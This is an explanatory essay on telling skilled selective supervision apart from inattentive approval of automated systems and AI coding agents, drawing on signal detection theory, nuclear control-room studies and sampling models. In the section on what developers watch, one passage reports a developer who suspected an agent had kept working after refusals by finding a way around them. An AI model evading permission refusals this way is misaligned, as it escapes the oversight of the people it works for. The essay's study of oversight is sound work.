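# Skilled selective supervision and inattentive approval of automated systems: how each works and how to tell them apart

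## Why two very different supervisors can leave the same approval record

A person responsible for an automated system, such as a power plant's control computer, an autopilot or an AI agent that writes software, usually lets most of what the system does pass without a close look. This can be good practice if the person is an experienced supervisor who knows which few signals are worth watching and steps in when one of them changes. It can also be neglect, if the person has simply got into the habit of clicking "approve". Both kinds of supervisor can each approve 97% of a system's requests, so a count of approvals can't tell them apart.

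The figure is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, and the company infers that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be true, and Anthropic has other evidence for it, but the rate alone would fit careful supervision of a system that seldom goes wrong just as well. The distinction matters because a firm whose human approvals are pro forma believes it has a control that it doesn't have. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent in this situation is working at a higher level of autonomy than its configuration states.

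### What a supervisor does

Engineers studied this kind of work, which they call supervisory control, long before AI agents existed. Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare the supervisor to a manager with human staff. The supervisor gives general directives, and the computer translates them into detailed actions and sends back a summary of the results. In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer responds to new information largely by itself, with only "blanket authorization" from the supervisor.

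The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, decides on the day's output and its limits, enters them into the control computer, and watches whether the plant keeps to them, adjusting a setting when it drifts. If something goes wrong that the automatic controller can't handle, she stops the process or runs it by hand. Afterwards she uses what happened to plan better. The steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate within moments, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons take the longest to reach the next plan.

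Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gives a slightly longer list, with a separate function between monitoring and intervening for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. The extra function is useful here because someone can keep the display open and keep approving, which looks like monitoring, and never discover anything.

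Sheridan and Hennessy assume that a person can't be aware of all the events in a complex, partly autonomous system at once, and they describe supervisors' behavior as intermittent. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the doors. The operator doesn't authorize each closing. Most closings need no action, and the record of those would look the same whether the operator was watching or asleep.

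### Approving beforehand, or watching and interrupting

A person can supervise an automated system by approving each step or by watching it run. Under step-by-step approval, the system halts before each action until the supervisor says yes or no, so every step leaves an entry in the log. To watch instead, users of AI agents often switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. The supervisor then controls the system by interrupting its work to correct, question or redirect it. Silence counts as consent, so only the interruptions leave a trace of the supervisor's judgment.

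Requiring approval before every step lets the supervisor block an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer database, but the supervisor must also answer a request for every harmless step. Watching the system avoids those requests but depends on a warning that comes early enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that the time between a cue and the failure it points to limits what an intervention can still prevent. Supervisory control in Sheridan's strict sense is closer to watching, because a system that must ask before every step has no blanket authorization.

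In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) drew on 19 experienced developers to adapt Sheridan's cycle for people who supervise coding agents. They split its monitoring step into monitoring, waiting and reviewing. Developers monitor when they read the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as it works. They wait when they leave it running and turn to something else, such as another agent or YouTube. They review when the agent has finished, by inspecting the code, running tests or trying the new feature. Monitoring and waiting can alternate within a single run. One developer described reading for a bit, doing something else, and coming back: "when I read and something seems really off, I stop it."

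The two supervisors are hard to tell apart from the approval log alone. Practiced supervisors routinely wait, and while waiting they show no outward sign of supervising. A developer who approves every command and then tests the result thoroughly has moved the effort to a later stage, which a list of approvals doesn't cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes oversight as changing form with experience rather than disappearing.

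Selective supervision means leaving routine steps unwatched while attending to a few informative signals and acting when they change. Inattentive approval means letting steps pass without examining them or watching any signal that would prompt an examination. It can be the end point of what human factors researchers call complacency, which is monitoring a system less than its risks warrant, usually after it has worked reliably. Most steps go unexamined in both cases, so the definitions depend on whether the person is watching for a reason to look, rather than on how many steps they examine. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a gradual build-up of evidence, in which overseers notice and interpret cues until they have enough to justify stepping in. An inattentive approver collects no evidence and so never has enough to justify it.

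### Measuring the difference

Signal detection theory expresses this contrast in numbers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that it applies whenever someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as diseased and healthy patients, or acceptable and unacceptable goods in a factory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for people who check AI output for errors. For a supervisor, the two kinds of thing are faulty steps and sound ones. The hit rate is the share of faulty steps that the supervisor stops or questions, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for sound steps.

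A supervisor's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on two separate properties, sensitivity and the response criterion. Suppose each step arouses some suspicion in the supervisor. Faulty steps arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some sound steps look bad and some faulty ones look fine. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty steps and for sound ones, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the supervisor can't tell them apart at all. The response criterion is the level of suspicion at which the supervisor objects. Lowering it raises both rates, so a nervous supervisor who rejects half of all steps at random will catch half of the faults without being able to recognize one. Only greater sensitivity, which means less overlap, can raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate at the same time.

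With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve, and c expresses the criterion. A c of zero favors neither response, and a positive c is a leaning toward letting things pass.

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. Supervisor A rejects 24 of the harmful requests and 6 harmless ones. Supervisor B pays no attention and rejects 30 requests at random. These random rejections represent objections unrelated to harm, such as a misclick or a change of plan.

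| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected, of 30 | 24 | about 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected, of 970 | 6 | about 29 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.6% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 3.3 | 0 |
| Response criterion (c) | about 0.8 | about 1.9 |
| Harmful requests let through | 6 | about 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.0062) is −2.50, a difference of about 3.3. For B, the two rates are equal, so the difference is zero.

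The match in the last row does not depend on specially chosen numbers. When 3% of requests are harmful, the approval rate equals 1 − (0.03H + 0.97F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. Many combinations of H and F give an approval rate of 97%, so very different supervisors can share it. A perfect supervisor rejects all 30 harmful requests and nothing else, while another might reject 30 harmless requests and catch no harmful ones. Because harmful requests are rare, the hit rate also has little effect on the approval rate. Going from catching no harmful requests to catching all of them, with the false alarm rate held constant, lowers the approval rate by only three percentage points.

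The share of correct decisions doesn't reliably measure a supervisor's skill either. A decides correctly 98.8% of the time and B about 94.2%, but someone who approves everything without looking scores 97%, more than B. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that most performance measures, including the proportion of correct responses and the hit rate alone, mix sensitivity with the general tendency to object.

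A lower approval rate doesn't show better supervision either. A third person exactly as sensitive as A, but with a neutral criterion, would reject about 29 of the harmful requests and 46 of the harmless ones, for an approval rate of roughly 92.5%. This supervisor would be more cautious than A but no more skilled. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the right criterion depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. If a missed harm were only as bad as a needless refusal, the best policy here would be to refuse only when the evidence was at least 32 times likelier to come from a harmful request than from a harmless one, since harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 970 to 30. A's criterion corresponds to a ratio of about 16, which suits someone who considers a missed harm twice as bad as a needless refusal. We should therefore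 expect a competent supervisor of a mostly sound system to have a high approval rate.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a similar concern. It opens with two forensic analysts who both trust their AI tools, and argues that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI will miss a shift in how much evidence each analyst demands. An approval rate conceals a further difference between A and B, who differ in sensitivity as well as in criterion.

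The d′ figures assume that impressions of wrongness are normally distributed, with the same spread for faulty and sound steps. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful, and it can't be tested with simple yes-or-no decisions. Thirty harmful requests is also a small sample, so a supervisor who catches 24 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. These limitations don't undermine the contrast between 3.3 and zero, but they would matter a good deal in a comparison of two reasonably attentive people.

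A and B differ in how their actions depend on the state of the system. B has a 3% chance of objecting whether or not a request is harmful, while A is about 130 times as likely to object to a harmful request as to a harmless one. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter on supervisory control, explains that operators must estimate what state the system is in before they can decide whether to intervene. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* adds a formal model in which people who work with a warning system do best by keeping two criteria, a strict one when the system shows no warning and a looser one when it does. Selective supervisors similarly have a low readiness to object most of the time, which rises sharply when a signal changes.

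An approval rate records how often the supervisor acted but not the state of the system each time. Reading the 30 rejected requests takes little time, and in the invented case it would separate the two supervisors, since 24 of A's rejections were justified against about one of B's. But this check doesn't count the harmful requests that a supervisor approved. A supervisor who rejected only one request in the whole thousand, a flagrantly harmful one, would pass it perfectly with a hit rate of 3%. To find the hit rate, somebody also has to check which of the approved requests were harmful. If the agent makes no harmful requests during the period, there is no hit rate to calculate, and an attentive supervisor and an inattentive one may both have approved everything.

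## Choosing the few signals worth watching

A supervisor who leaves most steps unread needs some way of knowing which ones to open. She has to rely on cues: a request that names an unfamiliar file, say, or a tank level that has begun to drift. Most features of a working system are no help, because they look the same whether or not anything is wrong. A diagnostic cue is much more likely when something is wrong than when all is well, and the likelihood ratio expresses how much more likely:

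likelihood ratio = P(cue | fault) ÷ P(cue | no fault)

Here P(cue | fault) is the share of faulty steps that show the cue, and P(cue | no fault) is the share of sound steps that do. If the ratio is 1, the cue is uninformative. Seeing the cue is a reason for suspicion if the ratio is above 1 and for reassurance if it is below 1.

How suspicious the supervisor should become also depends on how common faults are. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

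odds of a fault after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

If 1 step in 200 is faulty, the odds of a fault are 1 to 199. A cue that is 40 times as likely in a faulty step as in a sound one raises the odds to 40 to 199, a probability of about 17%. A reassuring sign that is one-fifth as likely in a faulty step as in a sound one lowers the original odds to 0.2 to 199, a probability of about 0.1%.

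A cue can be worth watching even if only 17% of the steps that show it are faulty. Suppose 100 of 20,000 steps are faulty, and the cue appears in 80 of those and in 398 (2%) of the 19,900 sound ones. A supervisor who opens every step that shows the cue will open 478, or 2.4% of the total. About five in six will be sound, but the steps she opens will contain 80 of the 100 faults. The same number of random spot checks would turn up two or three.

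The cue's absence is informative too. In this example, 20% of faulty steps and 98% of sound ones lack the cue, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. About 1 in 1,000 of the steps this supervisor passes unread is faulty, while the figure for an inattentive approver is still 1 in 200.

When faults are rare, a cue's value depends heavily on how seldom it appears in sound steps. A cue that appears in every faulty step and in half of the sound ones has a ratio of only 2, and seeing it raises the probability of a fault from 0.5% to about 1%. A cue that appears in 10% of faulty steps and 0.1% of sound ones has a ratio of 100 and raises the probability to 33%. But 90% of faults never show this cue, so its absence barely lowers the probability of a fault. A supervisor therefore does better with a few cues that respond to different faults. Seeing two cues together, each with a ratio of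 40, would raise the probability to 89%, provided that neither repeats the other's information.

### Finding relevant changes in a noisy control room

A cue's likelihood ratio depends on the situation. Su and Yurcik (2005) explain in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* that the same alarm in a nuclear power plant may appear both when a component isn't working and when someone is repairing it. An operator who doesn't know about the repair will take the alarm too seriously.

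A field study at two Canadian nuclear plants contradicted the common assumption, described by Roth in *Finishing the Interface Design*, that monitoring a plant in normal operation is mainly a matter of staying alert. Psychologists call that kind of work a vigilance task, in which someone waits through a long, quiet period for a rare and often faint signal. One plant's control room consisted almost entirely of analog, hard-wired instruments, while the other was newer and slightly more computerized. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours in total.

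Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) conclude in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* that the hard part of monitoring is identifying and pursuing relevant findings while many irrelevant things are also changing. A control room typically has hundreds of indicators. According to Su and Yurcik's summary of the study, some component or instrument was always missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair, so operators had trouble establishing what a normal reading would be. The alarms took no account of context, and operators could spend excessive time filtering them.

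Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, describe a shutdown at a Brazilian plant during which the shift supervisor authorized instrument tests earlier than the test procedure allowed. Alarms went off constantly, and the automatic controls began to block important systems. The reactor operator complained that the crew couldn't tell whether the stoppages came from the tests or from a real problem. The supervisor halted the tests after two hours, tried again later, and gave up after another hour. During the tests, alarms were little use as cues because they were likely to sound whether or not there was a real problem.

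Real emergencies also set off many alarms at once. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, cites an estimate that a severe nuclear failure could make 500 warning indicators change status in the first minute and more than 800 within two minutes. Because one failure pushes other parts of the plant out of their normal range, operators often can't interpret a warning on its own.

The Canadian operators improved their own cues by reducing meaningless changes on the displays, making important information stand out, and producing information that the designers had not provided. Roth calls this "finishing the design." For example, operators created new indicators and alarms, and left themselves visible reminders so they didn't have to keep everything in mind. They also changed set-points and alarm levels, as Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006) mention in *Safety implications of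 cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*. An operator filling a tank could, for instance, move the alarm level to the point at which she needs to close the valve, then attend to something else until the alarm sounds.

These strategies affect both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppressing an alarm on equipment under repair reduces how often it sounds without a new fault. Moving an alarm level closer to the normal reading makes a real drift more likely to set it off, but harmless fluctuations will also set it off more often.

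Some of the most useful information never appears on a panel. The Canadian operators talked to the outgoing shift, read the logs and walked around the plant, which gave them context for interpreting the instruments. At the Brazilian plant, a worker on his rounds noticed a leak in an auxiliary tank and telephoned the control room. The control room had no level alarm for that tank, only a chart recorder on a side panel, and a low level could have shut the reactor down.

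Informal cues can also mislead. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal describe a crew that needed a backup boiler during a shutdown. The paperwork correctly showed that boiler 1 was available. But one operator had heard that there was a scaffold beside it, doubted that it was ready, and decided to start boiler 2, which the previous shift had not tested. Boiler 2 failed to start. He went to look and reported half an hour later that the scaffold was no reason to keep boiler 1 off. His suspicion was reasonable, because a scaffold is more likely to be beside a boiler that is out of service than beside one that is ready, but the scaffold wasn't strong enough evidence to act on before someone had checked.

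In a follow-up study, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) spent about 88 hours observing 11 operators at a plant with more automation and more computer displays. The operators' strategies were largely similar to those in the older control rooms, but they usually carried them out through different behavior. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, an account of the same fieldwork, adds that the computerized room required more knowledge of the interface. Operators there had to narrow many options down to the ones that suited the situation, whereas operators in the older rooms had to add options that the fixed instruments lacked. Kluge mentions systems with 1,000 detailed displays and 20 overviews to choose from.

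Operators in the newer plant also managed their workload to keep it within their capacity. This is good evidence that experienced supervisors restrict their attention on purpose. However, the studies were field observations of what operators did, and they didn't measure what share of faults the operators' strategies caught.

### Learning what to ignore

People get better at many tasks partly by processing less of what is in front of them. The psychologists Hilde Haider and Peter Frensch call this information reduction. In *The Role of Information Reduction in Skill Acquisition* (1996), they asked people to check strings such as E [4] J K L, in which the number indicates how many letters of the alphabet to skip. During practice, errors in the strings occurred only around the number, so the letters at the end were redundant. Longer strings took longer to check at first, but length mattered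 less and less with practice, which suggests that people had stopped reading the redundant letters.

Good players in fast ball sports anticipate the ball from a few highly predictive features, such as the angle of a cricket bowler's wrist, according to research cited in *Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance* (Brouwers, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016). The paper also cites an experiment in which novice firefighters performed better when they could see only the kinds of information that skilled commanders had sought out. Part of an expert's advantage may therefore be knowing which information to ignore.

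Someone who has stopped reading the end of each string will miss a mistake there, however practiced she is. Information reduction is sound only while the ignored part stays uninformative, and a supervisor who never looks at that part cannot find out when that changes.

### Measuring how well people use cues

Psychologists at Macquarie University in Sydney and their colleagues have tried to measure differences in what they call cue utilization. They infer people's cues from behavior on a test called EXPERTise, since people can't always describe their own cues. The version for drivers includes spotting a ball in a road scene, judging how closely pairs of terms such as "heavy traffic" and "short-cut" are related, rating how much details mattered to a decision, and choosing a route after consulting a menu of information. People with strong cues should find the hazard quickly, distinguish sharply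 between relevant and irrelevant details, and go straight to the information they want instead of working down the menu in order.

Brouwers and colleagues gave this test to 58 students who could drive but had never controlled trains. The students then supervised a simulated rail network for 20 minutes. Even-numbered trains belonged on lines marked "even" and odd-numbered trains on lines marked "odd," but the program had set about half of the 67 trains on the wrong route. After a train appeared, the students had seven seconds to correct its route by clicking a switch.

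The researchers had expected everyone to slow down as the session went on, and the weaker cue users to slow down more. Everyone did slow down, but at similar rates in both groups. The larger difference was that the stronger cue users were slower. The 24 of them took an average of 2,080 milliseconds to correct a train, against 1,527 for the 34 weaker ones, and were no more accurate.

Brouwers and colleagues suggest that the stronger group had noticed there was plenty of time and saw no reason to hurry. But they may instead have been putting more effort into each decision. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 59 other students. For the last ten minutes, participants also had to write down each train's number and the time it appeared. If the stronger cue users were already working hard, the extra task should have slowed them noticeably.

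The second task mainly slowed the weaker cue users. Their response times rose when it began and kept rising, while those of the stronger group stayed fairly steady. The weaker group also reported a larger increase in mental workload. These results support the idea that the stronger cue users had been pacing themselves and had capacity to spare.

The claim that they lost no accuracy is less well supported. In both experiments about two-thirds of participants made at most one error, so a difference in accuracy would be hard to detect. The task also differs from ordinary supervision because half of the trains needed correcting, whereas a supervisor of a reliable system may see hundreds of correct steps before one fault. The experiments still give a good reason not to treat quick reactions as a sign of skill, since a slow response can come from someone who knows how much time she has or from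 someone who was looking elsewhere.

In *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019) studied the question in 38 professional controllers from four Australian electricity control rooms, who averaged nearly nine years in the job. The controllers took a version of EXPERTise with electrical diagrams and fault scenarios. Then, during two 20-minute periods of an ordinary working day, they wore eye-tracking glasses and a sensor above the right eyebrow that measured oxygen levels in the front of the brain. A larger rise in oxygen from the resting level suggests greater mental effort.

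In the first period, oxygenation rose by 1.10% among the 14 stronger cue users and by 2.21% among the 24 weaker ones. In the second, it rose by 0.95% and 2.23%. These results are adjusted for how demanding the controllers said their work was. The eye trackers detected no difference between the groups, although expert and novice pilots scan their instruments differently.

This fits the view that good cues make monitoring less effortful, but a person who has stopped paying attention would also show low effort. The study of professionals didn't measure how many faults anyone caught, so it can't rule out inattention. An earlier rail simulation by the same team did measure performance. As Sturman and colleagues summarize it, novices who used cues well showed smaller rises in oxygenation and a greater drop in how often their eyes stopped to look at something, while performing better than the others.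 Without the performance measure, their low effort could have been mistaken for inattention.

### When experience produces good cues

Supervisors may not acquire good cues simply through years of experience. In *Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control*, Wiggins, Auton and colleagues (2024) gave 21 controllers of high-voltage transmission networks a version of EXPERTise twice, a year apart. Years of experience explained only 2% of the variation in the second score, which was not statistically significant. The first year's score explained a further 21%, and how recently controllers had received formal training another 4%. How exciting they found their jobs explained the most, at 28%.

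These percentages are rough because they come from only 21 people. The link with excitement could run the other way, since people who understand what they are seeing may find the work more interesting. But the weak link with experience is plausible, because a controller can spend years watching a stable network and see very few events she could learn from.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offer a more general explanation of why experience helps in some jobs and not in others. Kahneman was known for studying errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein for studying firefighters and other experts whose intuitions served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for its cues to predict what happens, and the person must have a long opportunity to learn those regularities from prompt,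 clear feedback. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

A person who supervises a coding agent may meet these conditions for some faults and not for others. If the agent's code crashes, she finds out within minutes and can connect the crash with what she saw beforehand, but a security hole may surface months later or never. After a thousand approvals, she could trust her sense for unsafe code as much as her sense for code that won't run, though only the latter is well founded. She also learns little from refusals, because she seldom finds out whether the step she stopped would have done harm. And if the agent's developer replaces the underlying model, some of the regularities she has learned may disappear.

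### What developers watch in AI agents

Two studies from 2026 asked software developers how they supervise agents, and the answers include good cues, weak cues and some that aren't diagnostic. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers rarely followed an agent closely while it ran. The researchers think this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to check afterwards.

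Some developers watched for indirect signs of trouble, chiefly an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent "starts doing random things." Length may well indicate a problem, but difficult tasks also take a long time when nothing is wrong, so a supervisor has to know how long that kind of task normally takes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the cue may not work for later agents.

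After the agent finished, the developers relied on several shortcuts. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but a passing test is reassuring only to the extent that faulty code would have failed it. Several developers recognized this, and one argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests even if they never read the code.

Developers also relied on the agent's plan, assuming the agent would follow it. Reviewing a plan can reveal a bad approach, but the agent may still carry out a good plan carelessly. The agent's explanations have a similar weakness. One developer estimated that the explanations were wrong 10% of the time and said the agent sounded very confident regardless. If the agent sounds equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong, its confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help a reviewer tell which explanations are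 correct.

Some developers trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit," but he admitted that he was "not a judge of Go." Because he didn't know the cues that separate good Go from bad, he could have missed a fault that a Go programmer would notice at a glance, even though his review was exemplary by the usual measures of diligence.

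Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
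| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Supervisors most often look closer when a system asks to write, delete or gain privileges. These requests mainly indicate how much damage a fault could do, so it makes sense to check them more carefully. But a write request by itself is weak evidence that anything is wrong, since a coding agent can hardly do its job without writing files.

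An unexpected request is better evidence of a fault, because it should be much rarer when the agent is doing what the developer asked. Two-thirds of respondents (67.3%) were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. One interviewee combined the two considerations by paying closest attention to unexpected write requests. However, a supervisor must have some idea of what the agent ought to do next to be surprised by a request. An inattentive approver who has lost track of the task has no such expectation, so a strange request doesn't surprise them.

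Something missing can also be a cue. One developer steps in when an agent claims to have made a change but doesn't show it. Another refused several requests, noticed that the agent had stopped asking but was still working, and suspected that it had found a way around the refusals. Neither cue appears in a permission request, so a person who reads every request and nothing else would miss both.

People may overstate their care in these self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have really become less careful. The figure for approval by default is harder to interpret. Some interviewees gave agents blanket permission but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. They had decided in advance which few actions deserved their attention. Others clicked through familiar prompts without looking closely, and one described letting the agent run and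 hoping for the best.

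## Deciding how often to look and what to leave unwatched

A supervisor who knows which signals matter still has to decide how often to look at each one. Every look takes time from other signals and other work, so it can be right to leave something unwatched for minutes or hours. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) starts from the fact that people see fine detail only at the center of their gaze, so they have to look at two instruments one at a time if the instruments are far enough apart. Looking at a source of information from time to time instead of continuously is called sampling.

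### Matching looks to the speed of change

The psychologist John Senders proposed that an instrument needs looks in proportion to how fast its reading changes. He took the rule from the sampling theorem used in communications engineering. A fluctuating reading is a mixture of slower and faster waves, and its bandwidth, W, is the frequency of the fastest one. To reconstruct the reading from separate looks, an observer needs at least two looks per cycle of that wave:

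looks per second = 2W

If a tank's level takes at least an hour to rise and fall, an operator can follow it by checking every half hour. A pressure gauge that can rise and fall within a minute needs checking every 30 seconds.

Senders tested the rule on five students, who watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, report that the rate of looking rose almost in a straight line with bandwidth. The slope was 2.44, fairly close to the predicted 2. Senders later ran four experiments with six dials and five high school students. The line was just as straight but much flatter:

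looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

By this formula, the students looked at the slowest dial about every 5 seconds, when according to the theory they should have looked every 17. They looked at the fastest dial about every 2 seconds, when they should have looked every second.

The students may have used how fast each pointer was moving as well as where it was. An observer who uses both needs only half as many looks, which is almost exactly how often the students looked at the fastest dial. But the slowest dial would then have needed a look only every 33 seconds, and the students looked at it more often, perhaps because they forgot where the pointer had been. *Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) describes a model of pilots' awareness in which knowledge of an instrument starts to fade as soon as the pilot looks away and is almost gone after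 about a minute.

Senders also suggested mental overload as an explanation. The theory alone doesn't predict more overload with six dials than with four, because both sets had the same total bandwidth and so each required 2.4 looks a second. But the two extra dials gave the students more to remember.

Eisma and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, repeated the six-dial study with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar at every crossing. Their looks followed nearly the same line as in Senders's data, and the slope rose from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last. This was surprising because the students had practiced for only 20 seconds on a single dial, and Senders had thought his theory applied only to experienced observers who had learned how each dial behaved.

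They seem to have managed by reacting to the pointers' position and speed. A student was two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. Students also looked more at fast-moving pointers, and a normally slow pointer that happened to move quickly drew about as much attention as the fast ones. Eisma and colleagues call this conditional sampling and argue that the students noticed some of the movement in their peripheral vision. A supervisor can't notice an AI agent's activity this way when the agent is running in a hidden window.

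Senders and colleagues had already suggested a version of conditional sampling that doesn't need peripheral vision, in which each reading determines how soon the observer looks again. Suppose a tank must not go above 90% full and its level can rise by at most 2 percentage points a minute. An operator who sees 40% can safely wait 25 minutes before looking again, but one who sees 80% can wait only five.

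The position of the dials also affected where the Delft students looked, although it made no difference to what the dials showed. The slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the display and 0.44 when the two slowest were there. The students looked at the slowest dial about twice as often in the second layout as in the first.

The students caught only about half of all crossings within half a second, and only 31% of those on the slowest dial. Someone who must react at once may need to look more often than the sampling theorem requires, because the theorem reconstructs a reading from looks both before and after a given moment, and a supervisor has only the earlier ones. The crossings also came about once a second, so the experiment is better evidence of how people divide their looks than of how well they would catch one fault in a quiet week.

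### Weighing the cost of a look

An observer should consider harm as well as speed of change, because missing a change on one instrument may do far more harm than missing it on another. In a model by Carbonell, which Eisma and colleagues summarize, instruments form a queue for the observer's attention. The risk of leaving an instrument unwatched is the probability that it will cross a limit multiplied by the harm that would result. That probability grows with the time since the last look, and the observer should look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

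For a single system, similar reasoning gives a best interval between looks. Let T be the interval, c the cost of one look, λ (lambda) the number of faults per minute, and k the cost of each minute that a fault goes undetected. Looking costs c/T per minute. Since a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, it runs for T/2 on average before the next one and costs kT/2. The average total cost per minute is therefore

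c/T + λkT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λk/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λk))

Suppose an AI agent on auto-approve goes off course once every 50 hours on average. Each look takes the supervisor 10 seconds, and each minute of misdirected work takes her four minutes to fix. In minutes, c is 1/6, λ is 1/3,000 and k is 4, so T is √250, or about 16 minutes.

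| Time between looks | Spent looking, per hour | Lost to undetected faults, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 seconds | 2 seconds | 602 seconds |
| 8 minutes | 75 seconds | 19 seconds | 94 seconds |
| 16 minutes | 38 seconds | 38 seconds | 76 seconds |
| 32 minutes | 19 seconds | 77 seconds | 96 seconds |
| 60 minutes | 10 seconds | 144 seconds | 154 seconds |

This supervisor loses about eight times as much time by looking every minute as by looking every 16 minutes. Never looking is even worse. If a fault then ran for four hours before someone else noticed it, the damage would average 19 minutes for every hour the agent worked.

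She doesn't need to know the fault rate precisely, because halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only about a quarter. Because of the square root, the best interval also changes fairly little when the system changes. If faults become ten times as common, she should look about every 5 minutes, roughly three times as often as before.

Even at the best interval, a fault will run for 8 minutes on average before she sees it, and sometimes for almost 16. A late detection therefore doesn't prove complacency, which has to be judged against the best sampling rate, not constant watching.

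The formula assumes that faults begin at random and at a steady rate, that nothing else alerts the supervisor, and that every look reveals any fault in progress. If alarms reported three-quarters of the faults, she would be looking only for the rest, and the best interval would double to about 32 minutes. If instead there were no alarms and each look had only a 50% chance of revealing a fault, the best interval would fall to about 9 minutes. The 9-minute figure assumes that missing a fault once doesn't make her more likely to miss it again. A supervisor who doesn't know what the fault looks like will keep missing it however often she looks.

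The steady rate is probably the least realistic assumption. A coding agent may be more likely to go wrong just after it receives new instructions or reaches an unfamiliar part of the program, so it makes sense to look more often then and less often during routine work.

People sometimes look more often than they need to. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) gave participants a prediction task in which they chose when to sample a randomly varying signal and how to set a control. Each sample carried a penalty, as did the gap between the signal and the control setting. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when the best strategy called for them. The students in the six-dial experiments likewise looked at the slowest dials more often than Senders's theory required. But people in a laboratory know that something will happen and that someone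 is measuring their response, which may not be true of a supervisor on an ordinary day.

### When the next look would be too late

The interval formula applies to damage that builds up steadily until someone stops it. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, all the harm happens at once, and the loss is the same whether the supervisor looks a minute or an hour later. Periodic looks don't protect against this kind of fault, so she has to check the step before it runs or take away the agent's permission to carry it out.

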